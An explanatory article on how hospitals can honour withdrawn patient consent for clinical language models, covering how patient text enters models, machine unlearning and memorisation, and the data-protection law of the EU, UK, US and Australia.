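# Handling withdrawn patient consent in clinical language models

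## Clinical language models and what withdrawal asks of them

A clinical language model is a language model that a hospital, vendor or research group has trained or adapted on patient records. Like any language model, it consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Hospitals use such models to summarise notes, assign diagnosis codes, find facts in long charts and estimate risks such as readmission. Some of the records come from patients who gave consent and can later withdraw it. Staff can handle a withdrawal fairly easily in a database by deleting the patient's rows, but a trained model has no such rows because training blends the effect of every record into the same weights.

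*A new playbook for patient privacy in the age of foundation models* (2025), from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi that specialises in AI, says that deleting a patient's row of data used to be enough. In *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*, Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026) argue that hospitals should now plan for withdrawal as a foreseeable event in a model's life. They find that buyers rarely specify any means of removal and that deployed systems seldom support one.

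### How patient text reaches a model

Patient text can take five routes into a clinical language model, and the route largely decides how hard a withdrawal is to honour.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge unlabelled collection. Most hospitals start from a model someone else has pretrained, but NYU Langone Health in New York pretrained its own. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, a family of models called Lang1 with up to 7 billion parameters (individual weights). The team combined 627 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text with 80 billion tokens from the hospital's own records, which comprised about 180 million notes written between 2003 and 2023 on 11.7 million patients. Training the 1-billion-parameter version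 took roughly 30 days on 64 high-end processors and cost about $180,000, and retraining it from scratch to remove one patient would cost about the same.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. For one of Lang1's tasks, the NYU team used discharge notes from 421,429 patients, each labelled with whether the patient was back in hospital within 30 days, and trained the model to pick the right label. Before fine-tuning, Lang1 predicted such outcomes about as well as chance, however long the pretraining ran. Notes can also enter fine-tuning indirectly. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes a method that arranges each patient's notes into a timeline and generates questions and answers from it. One patient's chart becomes a set of derived examples, and deleting the original notes does not remove these from the training file.

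Training an adapter is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. The developer freezes the existing weights and trains a few small matrices beside them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 16 adds the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Training adjusts only the 131,072 numbers in these two matrices, under 1% of the original. *Towards Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays* (2026) reports adapters of this rank on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026), which used medical exam questions and no patient data, the whole adapter for a much smaller model was a 40 MB file. Adapters are attractive for handling withdrawals because everything the hospital's own training added sits in one file,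 which staff can delete without changing the base model. However, what the model learned from different patients is mixed together in that file as thoroughly as in any other set of weights.

Retrieval, by contrast, involves no training. When a clinician asks a question, the software looks up stored notes and passes them to the model as text. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 months of use of Scout, a retrieval tool at Duke University Health System. Scout searches one patient's chart, writes an answer with a citation for each claim, and keeps no memory between tasks. The search step matters because charts are long. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 400 notes per patient in a sample of 68 Stanford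 patients, and 9,319 in the longest chart. It compares software that picks passages by shared words with software that picks them by similarity of meaning. The second kind usually relies on a stored index of numbers computed from the notes, so deleting a note also requires deleting its entries from the index. Apart from that, removal from a retrieval system is largely a matter of deleting documents, as Porter and colleagues say.

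Usage logs are the easiest route to overlook. Scout's users ran 80,465 tasks on 37,002 patient records, and Duke stored the prompts and responses. Users had to acknowledge that this logging served safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development. A logged response may summarize a whole hospital stay, so a hospital can delete a patient's notes from the retrieval store and still hold a summary of them in the logs. If a developer later fine-tunes a model on those logs, patient information that was previously used only in prompts and responses also shapes the model's weights.

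### Why deleting the note leaves the weights alone

Consider an invented note: "Church organist, 71. Stomach cramps after stripping lead paint from organ pipes. Allergic to penicillin."

During fine-tuning, the software gives the model the beginning of the note and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. It then works out, for each trainable weight, which small change would have made the right token more likely, and makes that change. In symbols,

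θ_new = θ_old − η ∇ℓ(θ_old; note)

where θ stands for all the trainable weights, ℓ measures the prediction error on this note, ∇ℓ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. In practice the software averages over a handful of notes at a time. The next step starts from θ_new, so its adjustment already depends a little on the organist. After many thousands of steps no weight belongs to her, and few are entirely free of her influence.

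When the organist withdraws her consent, a member of staff deletes her row. The model's weights are in a separate file with no link to that row, so the deletion does not change them. Subtracting the original adjustment from her data would not undo its effect either, because all the later training steps built on it.

How much the model retains from her note depends on how unusual the note is. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure Feldman proposed in 2020, which is the probability that a model gets a record right when training included it, minus the probability when training left it out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model trained on the note completes "stripping lead paint from" with "organ pipes" 30% of the time, and a model trained without it does so 0.1% of the time. The score would be 0.299, which is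 high. The two models would barely differ on "Allergic to penicillin", since thousands of other notes contain the same words.

Triantafillou and colleagues review studies that find models memorise atypical records most. This is a problem for hospitals, whose atypical records include those of people with rare diseases. Details other than a name can also identify a patient. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), which tests models fine-tuned on real patient records, counts patients' professions among the sensitive details it looks for.

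### Three requests that sound alike

A patient who tells the front desk "I don't want AI using my records" could be asking for an end to future training on those records, removal of what past training learned from them, or care without the model. Patients often lack the information to say which. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in which 16% said a healthcare provider had used AI in their care, 37% thought none had, and 46% did not know. In an American Medical Association survey the same year, 72% of physicians said they used AI for at least one of 17 listed purposes.

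The paperwork adds to the confusion. *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out* (Rosenblat, 2026) describes consent forms so broad that they cover everything from training doctors to training AI. When Rosenblat tried to opt out of sharing health data, the process involved a notary, and employees gave out wrong information.

Excluding a patient's data from future training is the easiest withdrawal request to grant. The hospital puts the patient on an exclusion list and checks the list whenever it assembles a new dataset. *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation*, which concerns photographs of faces, says consent forms should guarantee at least this exclusion and disclose that a model already trained may keep what it learned. Some legal opt-outs also apply only to future use.

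Even this modest promise can be incomplete. Researchers trained the Foresight model on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. It learned from coded events such as admissions and prescriptions, and the team hoped to add clinicians' notes later. ZME Science reported that the project would leave out people who had declined to share their family doctor's records, but that their opt-out did not cover hospital visits or vaccinations. Nobody could remove a person's record after training. NHS England paused the project in 2025 after doctors' representatives said that nobody had told them about this use of family doctors' data, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025).

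Removal of past learning is the only one of the three requests that calls for different weights.

A request for care without the model concerns what happens in the consulting room. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) describes the unease of patients and practitioners about AI tools that record therapy sessions. A patient who objects to the recorder may have no view on training, and switching the recorder off does not change a model already trained on their old notes. Another patient may want their data removed from the model's weights but still be glad to have the model check their prescriptions.

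| Where the patient's text went | Stop on future training | Removal of past learning | Care without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Leave the notes out of the next collection | Change or replace the base model | Do not run the model on this patient |
| Fine-tuning | Leave out the notes and any examples derived from them | Change or replace the fine-tuned weights | Do not run the model on this patient |
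| Adapter | As for fine-tuning | Change or replace the adapter and keep the base | Do not run the model on this patient |
| Retrieval store | Keep the store out of training datasets | No learning to remove; delete copies and index entries if the request covers them | Block look-ups of this chart |
| Logs | Keep this patient's entries out of training datasets | Needed only if someone has trained on the logs | No new entries; old ones stay until someone deletes them |

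### What counts as removal

Machine unlearning is the removal of what a model has already learned. Researchers have used the term so loosely that Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask their colleagues to keep it for one meaning. The full training dataset D consists of the forget set F, which is the data to remove, and the retain set R, which is everything else. Here, F contains all the training examples from patients who withdrew. The retrained reference is the model that the same training procedure would have produced from R alone, and it is the standard for judging any removal.

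Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data give slightly different weights. The definitions therefore compare probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if the models it yields have the same distribution as models trained on R. The obvious way to get there is to retrain without F, in whole or in the part of the system that F touched. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights and only aims to land close to the retrained reference. One common definition of "close" uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models,

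Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome is more than about 1.11 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. Proving such a bound for a large language model is another matter, and most methods for editing weights come without one.

Blocking the organist's name with a filter, or training the model further to decline questions about her, is not unlearning in this sense. Yoon and colleagues point out that output filters leave the weights unchanged, and that rephrasing a question is often enough to recover what a model had supposedly forgotten. A model that has successfully unlearned her note can still get some of its contents right. The retrained reference model would still predict "penicillin" after "Allergic to", and the unlearned model should too. Unlearning only has to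 remove the extra knowledge that came from training on her note. Even retraining from scratch would not let a hospital keep a promise that "the model will know nothing about you".

### A hospital group with ten withdrawals a month

As an example, a hypothetical hospital group fine-tunes an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run, on the notes of 200,000 patients. It receives 10 withdrawals a month and expects to use the model for five years. The figures are invented, but the choice of model is realistic. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, a study from Lausanne University Hospital, used only open models of 1 to 24 billion parameters because the hospital had limited computing capacity and its rules kept patient data away from outside services. *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives*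 describes a similar plan for the US Veterans Affairs system, with small open-weight models on local machines.

The invented group did not pretrain the base model and cannot change its training data. Its retrained reference is therefore the published base model, fine-tuned again without the patients who withdrew. If a patient's details were somehow already in the base model, they would remain there after the group unlearned that patient's fine-tuning data.

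Ten patients a month is 0.005% of the invented group's 200,000, and five years of withdrawals comes to 600 people, or 0.3%. Both shares are far smaller than those tested in research described by MBZUAI, which removed 3%, 6% and 10% of the patients from a model that reads chest X-rays together with their reports. The researchers found it harder to protect the model's general performance at the top of that range. The number of notes affected each month is harder to predict than the number of patients. NYU's collection averages about 15 notes per patient, while the Stanford sample had a median of 400, so ten withdrawals might mean 150 notes or 4,000.

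Five years of withdrawals differ from a single deletion because the work has to be repeated. A hospital that faced one withdrawal could retrain and thoroughly test its model once. If the invented group collects its requests into monthly batches, as MBZUAI suggests hospitals could, it will produce 60 changed models. Each must be free of the data of everyone who has withdrawn so far, so the model in month 40 has to match a reference trained without 400 people, not just the latest ten. If the group edits weights instead of retraining, each edit starts from the result of the previous one, so small errors may add up.

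Each of those 60 models is also used in other people's care. Porter and colleagues warn that removing some patients' data can also remove useful knowledge, and give the example of a skin-cancer model that unlearns one group's melanoma cases and then does worse on patients with similar skin. *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records* (2026) is about this kind of uneven harm. Porter and colleagues propose that hospitals treat every unlearning run like any other regulated update to a clinical model, with limits on lost performance fixed in advance, separate checks on vulnerable groups and a named body that signs off. For the invented group, that means a clinical release every month for five years, each prompted by about ten people's withdrawals.

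## What the law requires when a patient withdraws consent

Whether the hypothetical hospital group is legally required to change 60 models for its patients depends largely on choices it made before it trained any of them. European hospitals refer this question to their data protection officer, a specialist they must appoint by law. The officer first checks whether training relied on consent, since otherwise there is nothing to withdraw. The officer then determines whether the duty to delete covers the training dataset, the model or both, and looks for exceptions.

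### Did training rely on consent?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, places most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Here, that is the hospital group. A controller needs a legal basis under Article 6 for any use of personal data. Health data needs a second justification, because Article 9 bans its use outside a list of exceptions. These include explicit consent, providing care, protecting public health, and scientific research that EU or national law provides for.

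Few of the consent forms that patients sign supply the GDPR legal basis for training a model. In a 2019 opinion on clinical trials, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national privacy regulators sit, distinguished consent to take part in a trial from consent as a legal basis for using personal data. Consent to take part is an ethical safeguard, and the sponsor may still use the trial data on another legal basis. Britain's Health Research Authority likewise tells NHS bodies and universities that their legal basis will normally be a task in the public interest.

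Suppose the church organist from the earlier example writes to the group to withdraw. If the group relied on her explicit consent to train its model, Article 7(3) lets her withdraw at any time and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting was. Her withdrawal does not make the earlier training unlawful, but the group must stop anything it is still doing with her data on the basis of that consent. The EDPB added in its 2020 guidelines on consent that a controller cannot switch to a different legal basis once consent is withdrawn. It is unsettled whether keeping and using the model counts as continuing to use her data.

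If the group relied on public interest instead, she has no GDPR consent to withdraw, and the officer should treat her letter as an objection under Article 21. Her position is weaker there because she must give reasons that relate to her own situation, and the group can refuse if it shows compelling grounds that override hers. For research, it can refuse if the work is necessary for a public-interest task.

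The group might also say that it de-identified the notes. If it replaced names with codes and kept the key, the notes are only pseudonymised and are still personal data for the group, though they may not be for a vendor. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) summarises EDPS v SRB, a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for every person in every case. The GDPR could therefore apply to the hospital that supplied the notes but not to a vendor with no key and no realistic way to identify patients. A vendor would find this difficult to claim for clinical text, since a line about an organist stripping lead paint may identify her to anyone from her town.

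Under Article 11, controllers who cannot tell whose data they hold need not collect extra information just to answer requests. The rights in Articles 15 to 20, including erasure, do not apply unless the person supplies details that make identification possible. France's regulator, the CNIL, applies this to training data in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). In its view, a developer need not keep identifying details solely so that people can withdraw consent later, provided it told them this before they consented. A vendor might be able to use this argument, but a hospital that still holds the key linking records to patients hardly can.

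### What the hospital must delete from its datasets

Article 17 of the GDPR contains the right to erasure. When a person withdraws consent and no other legal ground supports the use of their data, the controller must delete the data without undue delay. A hospital keeps the patient's chart because it needs the chart for their care and national law usually requires it to keep medical records for years. No other legal ground supports keeping the copy in the fine-tuning dataset, so the controller must delete it, along with any questions and answers that the developer generated from it.

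The CNIL regards erasing data from a training dataset as much the same problem as erasing it from any other large dataset. Under Article 19, the hospital must also tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL suggests automated interfaces for passing on these notices, or at least logs of who downloaded what. It also recommends licence terms that oblige anyone reusing a dataset to apply later erasures. A developer who builds an imaging model from someone else's medical dataset should record the source and, where possible, how to contact it.

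Two exceptions in Article 17(3) seem to fit hospitals. Article 17(3)(c) covers processing for reasons of public interest in public health. It could apply to a programme that tracks an epidemic, but probably not to a tool that drafts discharge summaries. Article 17(3)(d) covers scientific research, but only where erasure is likely to make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

That test is demanding for the invented group, which would have trouble showing that losing ten patients a month seriously impairs anything. A registry of 40 people with one rare disease could easily show that such a loss does. Even if building the model was research, running it on the wards for five years is ordinary hospital work, which the exception does not obviously cover. France adds a national version of the research exception, and the CNIL insists that a controller who plans to use any such exception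 tell people in advance and give reasons when refusing a request.

### When a model counts as anonymous

Erasure rights cover personal data, so they apply to a model only if it contains personal data. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) in September 2024 whether models do, and the board answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024). It concluded that a model trained on personal data may or may not be anonymous, and that national regulators must judge each case.

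The board's test has two parts, and a model must pass both to count as anonymous. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant. So must the likelihood of obtaining such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident. The standard applies to every person whose data went into training. In judging likelihood, regulators consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including:

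- how unusual the training records are, and how the developer trained the model
- who can get at the model, including people who were never meant to
- what other information those people could have, and what it would cost them to get it
- the technology available now, and how it is developing

A hospital that claims its model is anonymous has to document the evidence, and the EDPB expects most models to need a thorough evaluation. Regulators should also consider what someone with direct access to the weights could do, so a filter on the chat window is not enough to show that the model is anonymous.

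If the model often completes "stripping lead paint from" with "organ pipes", anyone who knows the organist could recognise the rest of her note. That one note would probably stop the whole model from counting as anonymous under the board's test, which requires the likelihood to be insignificant for each person in the data.

Even then, the weights may not contain data about every patient. The CNIL asks the controller to establish whether a particular person's data is in the model. Where that is not obvious, the controller may be able to show that it cannot identify the person there, in which case Article 11 applies again. A patient whose notes contained only common phrases may have left no detectable trace. The outcome therefore depends heavily on tests of memorisation, and the CNIL is helping to build some. In *AI* (2025), the CNIL announced PANAME, a project with the French cybersecurity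 agency and two research partners to write software that assesses whether a model processes personal data.

### The dispute over personal data in weights

Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) argued in *Algorithms that remember* that a model which leaks its training data resembles a pseudonymised dataset, with the weights as the coded records and the attacker's other knowledge as the key. Because pseudonymised data is personal data under EU law, they concluded that a leaky model would be too. In one of their examples, researchers had attacked a model that chose doses of an anticoagulant and, using some demographic information about patients in its training data, recovered those patients' genetic markers.

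Hamburg's data protection authority argued the opposite in a discussion paper of July 2024, based on what a language model stores. A name may be split into tokens that also occur in thousands of other words, and training records only statistical relations between tokens. According to the authority, no stored item relates to a particular person in the way that an IP address does, for example. It did not deny that attacks can sometimes recover training text, but it doubted that attacks needing disproportionate effort or unlawful methods count as reasonable means of identification.

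Three conclusions followed. Storing a language model does not count as processing personal data. Patients can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model. Training a model unlawfully does not by itself make it unlawful to use the model afterwards.

The Swiss lawyer David Rosenthal replied to Hamburg's paper within days, arguing that whether weights hold personal data depends on who is using the model. They might hold personal data for a user likely to enter prompts that bring it out, but not for a user who never would. The EDPB's opinion came five months after the paper and carried more weight. The board accepted that a model's parameters differ from the original records and represent statistical relationships, but held that this does not matter, because information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and training data may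 remain "absorbed" in the parameters. The test is whether someone can extract the information by reasonable means.

Hamburg and the board disagree about whether to judge a model by its parts or by what the whole model outputs. The board's approach seems better for a clinical model fine-tuned on a few hundred thousand charts. A compressed patient database contains no readable names either, yet nobody would call it anonymous. Hamburg's point still has some force for patients with ordinary notes.

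No court has settled how Article 17 of the GDPR applies to trained weights, a question that Porter and colleagues described in July 2026 as legally untested. The nearest rulings come from copyright law, and they conflict. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A week earlier the High Court in London had held that the weights of Stability AI's image generator were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures. The EU's Court of Justice is now considering a copyright case about a chatbot. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered in November, advised the court that the questions about training are hypothetical and inadmissible. Even if the judges answer them, they will be interpreting copyright directives, not the GDPR.

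### If the weights do hold the patient's data

The most practical regulatory guidance on this point comes from the French data protection authority, the CNIL. The CNIL considers that erasure rights apply to a model that is not anonymous, but that what the controller has to do depends on proportionality. This means weighing the sensitivity of the data and the harm if the model discloses it against the feasibility of a remedy, the computing, money and staff it would need, and its environmental impact.

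Two of its examples show how such a request might be decided. In the first, a public figure asks the developer of a large language model to erase them from it, although the model correctly describes their public role. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. In the second, a claimant discovers that an insurer's model, trained on real claims, reveals how much they received. The controller must in principle offer the claimant a solution. A hospital's fine-tuned model looks much more like the insurer's because the data is sensitive, the people are private individuals, and retraining an adapter costs far less than pretraining a large model.

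The regulator's argument for balancing is weaker when a patient withdraws consent. It reasons that erasure mostly follows from an objection, which Article 21 lets a controller answer with compelling grounds of its own. Article 17(1)(b), which covers withdrawn consent, has no such clause, so a hospital that relied on consent would be unwise to assume that cost alone justifies refusing erasure. It might still argue that the general principle of proportionality protects it, but nobody has tried this argument in court either.

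The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy and allows controllers to retrain periodically, so that they can handle several requests at once. Controllers usually have one month to respond to a request. They can add two more when requests are complex or numerous, provided they tell the person. Suppose the invented group needs three weeks to retrain and test its model. If it freezes the training data every quarter, a patient who withdraws the day after a freeze waits nearly four months, which exceeds the three-month limit. If it freezes the data every two months, the longest wait is about 12 weeks, just within the limit. The group would then handle about 20 patients per batch and release 30 models in five years instead of 60. This assumes that the regulator would accept the extension every time, which is far from certain when the group knows in advance that requests will keep coming.

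When retraining cannot happen in time, or its cost is disproportionate, the regulator accepts output filters if the controller can show that they work and that users cannot get round them. Filters don't remove anything from the model, so a hospital could satisfy a regulator for the time being while the patient's data remains in it. The guidance favours general filters, such as software that detects and masks any personal details in the output, over a blacklist of people who have asked for erasure. A blacklist needs strong security of its own, and the way it changes the output can also reveal who is on it. If the filter blocks only one person's name, an outsider can guess that her records were in the training data.

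The guidance does not rule on methods that edit the weights directly, although the CNIL encourages research on them and warns that a refusal justified today may not be justified once the techniques improve. Porter and colleagues are more cautious. They think approximate unlearning may be inadequate when a patient withdraws consent, and that a hospital might need to fully retrain the model, use a method with a formal guarantee, or retire the model.

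Under the French guidance, the group's reply to the organist should say whether it understood her request to cover the dataset, the model or both, and what it has done about each. If the group has removed her notes from the dataset but its current model predates her withdrawal, it should tell her so. If it tested the model and found her data, it should confirm this and, if she asks for a copy, include examples of the output. If it tested the model and cannot rule out memorisation, it should say so. It can also invite her to send prompts that she believes reveal her data.

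### What a regulator can order

Regulators can take stronger measures when a controller breaks the law. The EDPB lists fines, temporary limits on processing, and erasure of the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, a regulator may order the controller to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. Any such order must be proportionate. The regulator weighs the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the volume of data, and what is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider whether the controller could remedy the breach by retraining the model.

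Training on valid consent was lawful, so a withdrawal alone does not expose a hospital to these orders. The hospital becomes exposed if it ignores a valid erasure request, or if its consent was defective from the start because the form never mentioned AI. In the second case, the regulator would be considering every patient who signed that form, which is far more than ten people a month.

When a hospital runs a model that a vendor built, the EDPB expects the hospital to have checked where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. The vendor may have to notify the hospital of erasures under Article 19 of the GDPR. If the vendor trained the model unlawfully but the model is truly anonymous, the EDPB accepts that the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, so the original breach should not affect the hospital's use of it.

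### Why the European Health Data Space looks only forward

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in 2025, will let researchers and companies apply for access to health data from across the EU for purposes that include training AI. Most of its rules on this secondary use apply from March 2029. Patients do not have to consent first, but Article 71 lets them opt out at any time, without giving reasons, and reverse that choice later.

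The opt-out works through data permits, which a national body issues to applicants so they can analyse data inside a secure computing environment. Once a patient has opted out, the body may not supply identifiable data about them under any later permit, but existing permits are unaffected. A developer who received a permit in May can therefore keep training on the records of a patient who opts out in June, and Article 71 does not require the developer to change the finished model. Porter and colleagues attribute this design partly to the scientific and practical difficulty of tracing one person's contribution after a model exists.

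The regulation also bars users from taking personal data out of the secure environment, a rule that may matter more for model weights. If a model trained inside the environment fails the EDPB's anonymity test, the developer arguably cannot take it out. That would protect patients before any withdrawal, though it is an inference from the text and nobody has yet had occasion to apply it.

### The Digital Omnibus

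These requirements could all change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. Rijo explains that the Commission split the package in two. The part about the AI Act became law in July 2026, while the part about data protection is still being negotiated. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament can begin once it has its own position. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that this should happen in February.

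The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify anyone from it. Vendors who receive coded notes would have gained most. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* reports that the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the change. The member states have kept the existing definition and propose instead that the EDPB issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying a person.

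A second change concerns sensitive data that ends up in AI training by accident. The Commission's wording, reproduced by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), would require a controller who finds such data in a training dataset or an AI model to remove it. The GDPR does not currently mention AI models, so this would be its first explicit duty to remove data from one. If removal would mean re-engineering the model, the controller could instead prevent the data from shaping outputs or reaching other people, according to the Commission's explanation quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

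Hospitals that fine-tune models on clinical notes cannot rely on that limit, because they aim to process sensitive data. The Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note* (2026) explains that the provision covers only controllers who end up with such data without aiming to process it. The Commission had in mind controllers like the developer of the group's base model, who collected text from the web and picked up some health details with it.

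The package would also confirm that companies can develop AI on the basis of "legitimate interest". In noyb's *AI*, the campaigner Max Schrems calls the member states' version a "digital expropriation" and says the profits of AI companies would usually outweigh people's privacy. Rudl notes that people would keep the right to object. The effect on clinical models is smaller than either account might suggest, because legitimate interest satisfies only Article 6, and a hospital would still need an exception under Article 9 for health data. Developers who find an exception other than consent would have less reason to ask patients for it, so fewer patients would have given consent that they could later withdraw.

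### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's main provisions after leaving the EU, including Articles 7, 11, 17 and 19. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) last substantially updated its guidance on AI and data protection in 2023. The guidance distinguishes models that contain personal data by design from models that might leak it by accident. The first group includes some older techniques, such as support vector machines, that store training examples, so a developer can look a person up in them. The ICO accepts that honouring an erasure request may mean retraining or deleting these models, and says retraining should not be too costly for an organisation with a well-run pipeline. A language model that memorised a patient's note falls in the second group, for which the guidance is less definite. Porter and colleagues cite the ICO for the view that individual rights may apply to personal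 data in the model itself.

The ICO is firmer about training datasets. It expects that erasing one person's data will rarely stop a developer from training a system, so developers will rarely have a good reason to refuse an erasure request. The ICO placed its guidance under review because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed parts of UK law. Under the Act, scientific research can be commercial and privately funded. This makes it easier for a vendor to invoke the research exception, but the vendor must still show that erasure would seriously impair the research.

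### The United States

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) gives patients no right to have their records erased. The rule binds most healthcare providers and insurers, and the contractors who handle data for them. It lets hospitals use records without permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include quality improvement. A hospital that trains a model for its own operations may therefore never have asked for the patient's authorisation, HIPAA's term for written permission.

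If a hospital did ask for authorisation, the patient may revoke it in writing at any time, except to the extent that the hospital has already acted in reliance on it. According to the Department of Health and Human Services, researchers may keep using information they already have as far as they need it to preserve the integrity of the study, for instance to account for the patient's departure, but the hospital may not send them anything further.

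The exception seems to cover a language model's completed training run comfortably, because the developer acted on the authorisation while it was valid and nothing in the rule requires retraining. A new training run on the old copy of the notes is harder to defend, because a new version of a product is not obviously necessary to the integrity of the earlier study.

HIPAA does not cover de-identified data. To de-identify a record, a hospital can have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small, or it can use the "safe harbor" method, which requires removing 18 kinds of identifier and having no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. The identifiers include names, most dates, small geographic areas and ages over 89. Occupation is not listed by name, so the organist's note, "Church organist, 71", would stay almost unchanged unless someone decided that her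 job falls under the final catch-all for unique characteristics. Once the note is de-identified, revoking the authorisation has no effect on it. A contractor may also de-identify records for its own later use if its agreement with the hospital allows this, and the patient will usually not hear about it.

State laws fill some of the gaps, mainly outside hospitals. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 lets people withdraw consent and have their health data deleted, including from backups, and requires the company to pass the deletion request on to everyone it shared the data with. The Act exempts information that HIPAA already protects and data de-identified to HIPAA's standard, and it does not mention trained models. Since January 2025, the definition of personal information in California's general privacy law has included AI systems capable of outputting such information, so a deletion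 request could in principle apply to a model. But that law also exempts most records that hospitals hold. Both laws could therefore apply to a wellness app that fine-tunes a chatbot on its users' symptom diaries, but not to a hospital's use of its patient charts.

The strongest American remedy comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Since 2019 it has repeatedly required companies to delete algorithms as well as data:

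- Cambridge Analytica (2019) had to delete data it had deceptively collected from Facebook users, and any algorithms derived from it.
- Everalbum (2021), a photo storage app, promised to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts, and kept them. It had to delete the photos and the face recognition models it had built with users' images.
- WW International (2022), formerly Weight Watchers, had collected children's data through a diet app without proper parental consent. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the algorithms built on that data.
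- Rite Aid (2023) had to delete images from its faulty face recognition system in pharmacies, along with models derived from them.

Everalbum is the closest parallel to a patient's withdrawal, because the company had told users that it would delete their data if they left. The FTC treated the models as the product of a broken promise, so it did not need to decide whether a photo was "in" the weights. A vendor who tells patients that they can withdraw and have their data deleted, then keeps selling a model trained on it, runs the same kind of risk regardless of what HIPAA allows. Orders to delete models are still a poor substitute for a right to deletion. Patients cannot demand them, they follow misconduct rather than withdrawal alone, and the FTC generally has no authority over non-profit organisations, which run many American hospitals.

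### Australia and the I-MED inquiry

Australia provides the clearest example of de-identification alone settling the legal question. In September 2024 the news site Crikey reported that I-MED, the country's largest radiology provider, had supplied patients' scans to Annalise.ai for AI training without the patients' knowledge. Annalise.ai was a joint venture between I-MED and the AI company Harrison.ai. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner opened preliminary inquiries and published its findings in 2025.

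Between 2020 and 2022, I-MED gave Annalise.ai fewer than 30 million patient studies, each a complete imaging session, along with their reports. It first removed or masked text in and around the images, replaced patient identifiers with scrambled codes, shifted dates, and grouped unusual values so that outliers would not stand out. Its contract barred Annalise.ai from trying to identify anyone. A very small number of records still contained personal details when shared, and the companies dealt with these once they were discovered.

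The commissioner, Carly Kind, concluded that the data was no longer personal information under the Privacy Act 1988 and closed the inquiries. I-MED therefore did not need consent to share it, so a patient who complained afterwards had no consent to withdraw. The Act also gave patients no general right to erasure. It only required an organisation to destroy or de-identify information it no longer needed.

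The finding depended on how thoroughly I-MED had removed identifying information from its scans, which are easier to clean than prose. A chest X-ray carries identifying text in predictable places, while an identifying detail like the organ pipes can appear anywhere in a clinical note. A hospital that wanted the same result for a language model would have to show that its software catches such details. A few records slipped through at I-MED, so the software will probably always miss some.

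### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Reach to datasets | Reach to models | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, training on consent | Withdrawal under Article 7(3) | Delete the training copy and notify recipients | Yes if the model is not anonymous, on the EDPB's view; untested in court | Another legal ground; public health; research that erasure would seriously impair; person not identifiable |
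| GDPR, training on public interest or legitimate interest | Objection under Article 21 | Stop using the data and delete it if the objection succeeds | As above; the CNIL weighs cost against harm | Compelling grounds; research necessary for a public-interest task; the Article 17 exceptions |
| European Health Data Space (secondary use mostly from 2029) | Opt-out under Article 71 | No supply under later permits | None for models trained under earlier permits | Limited national overrides for public-interest purposes |
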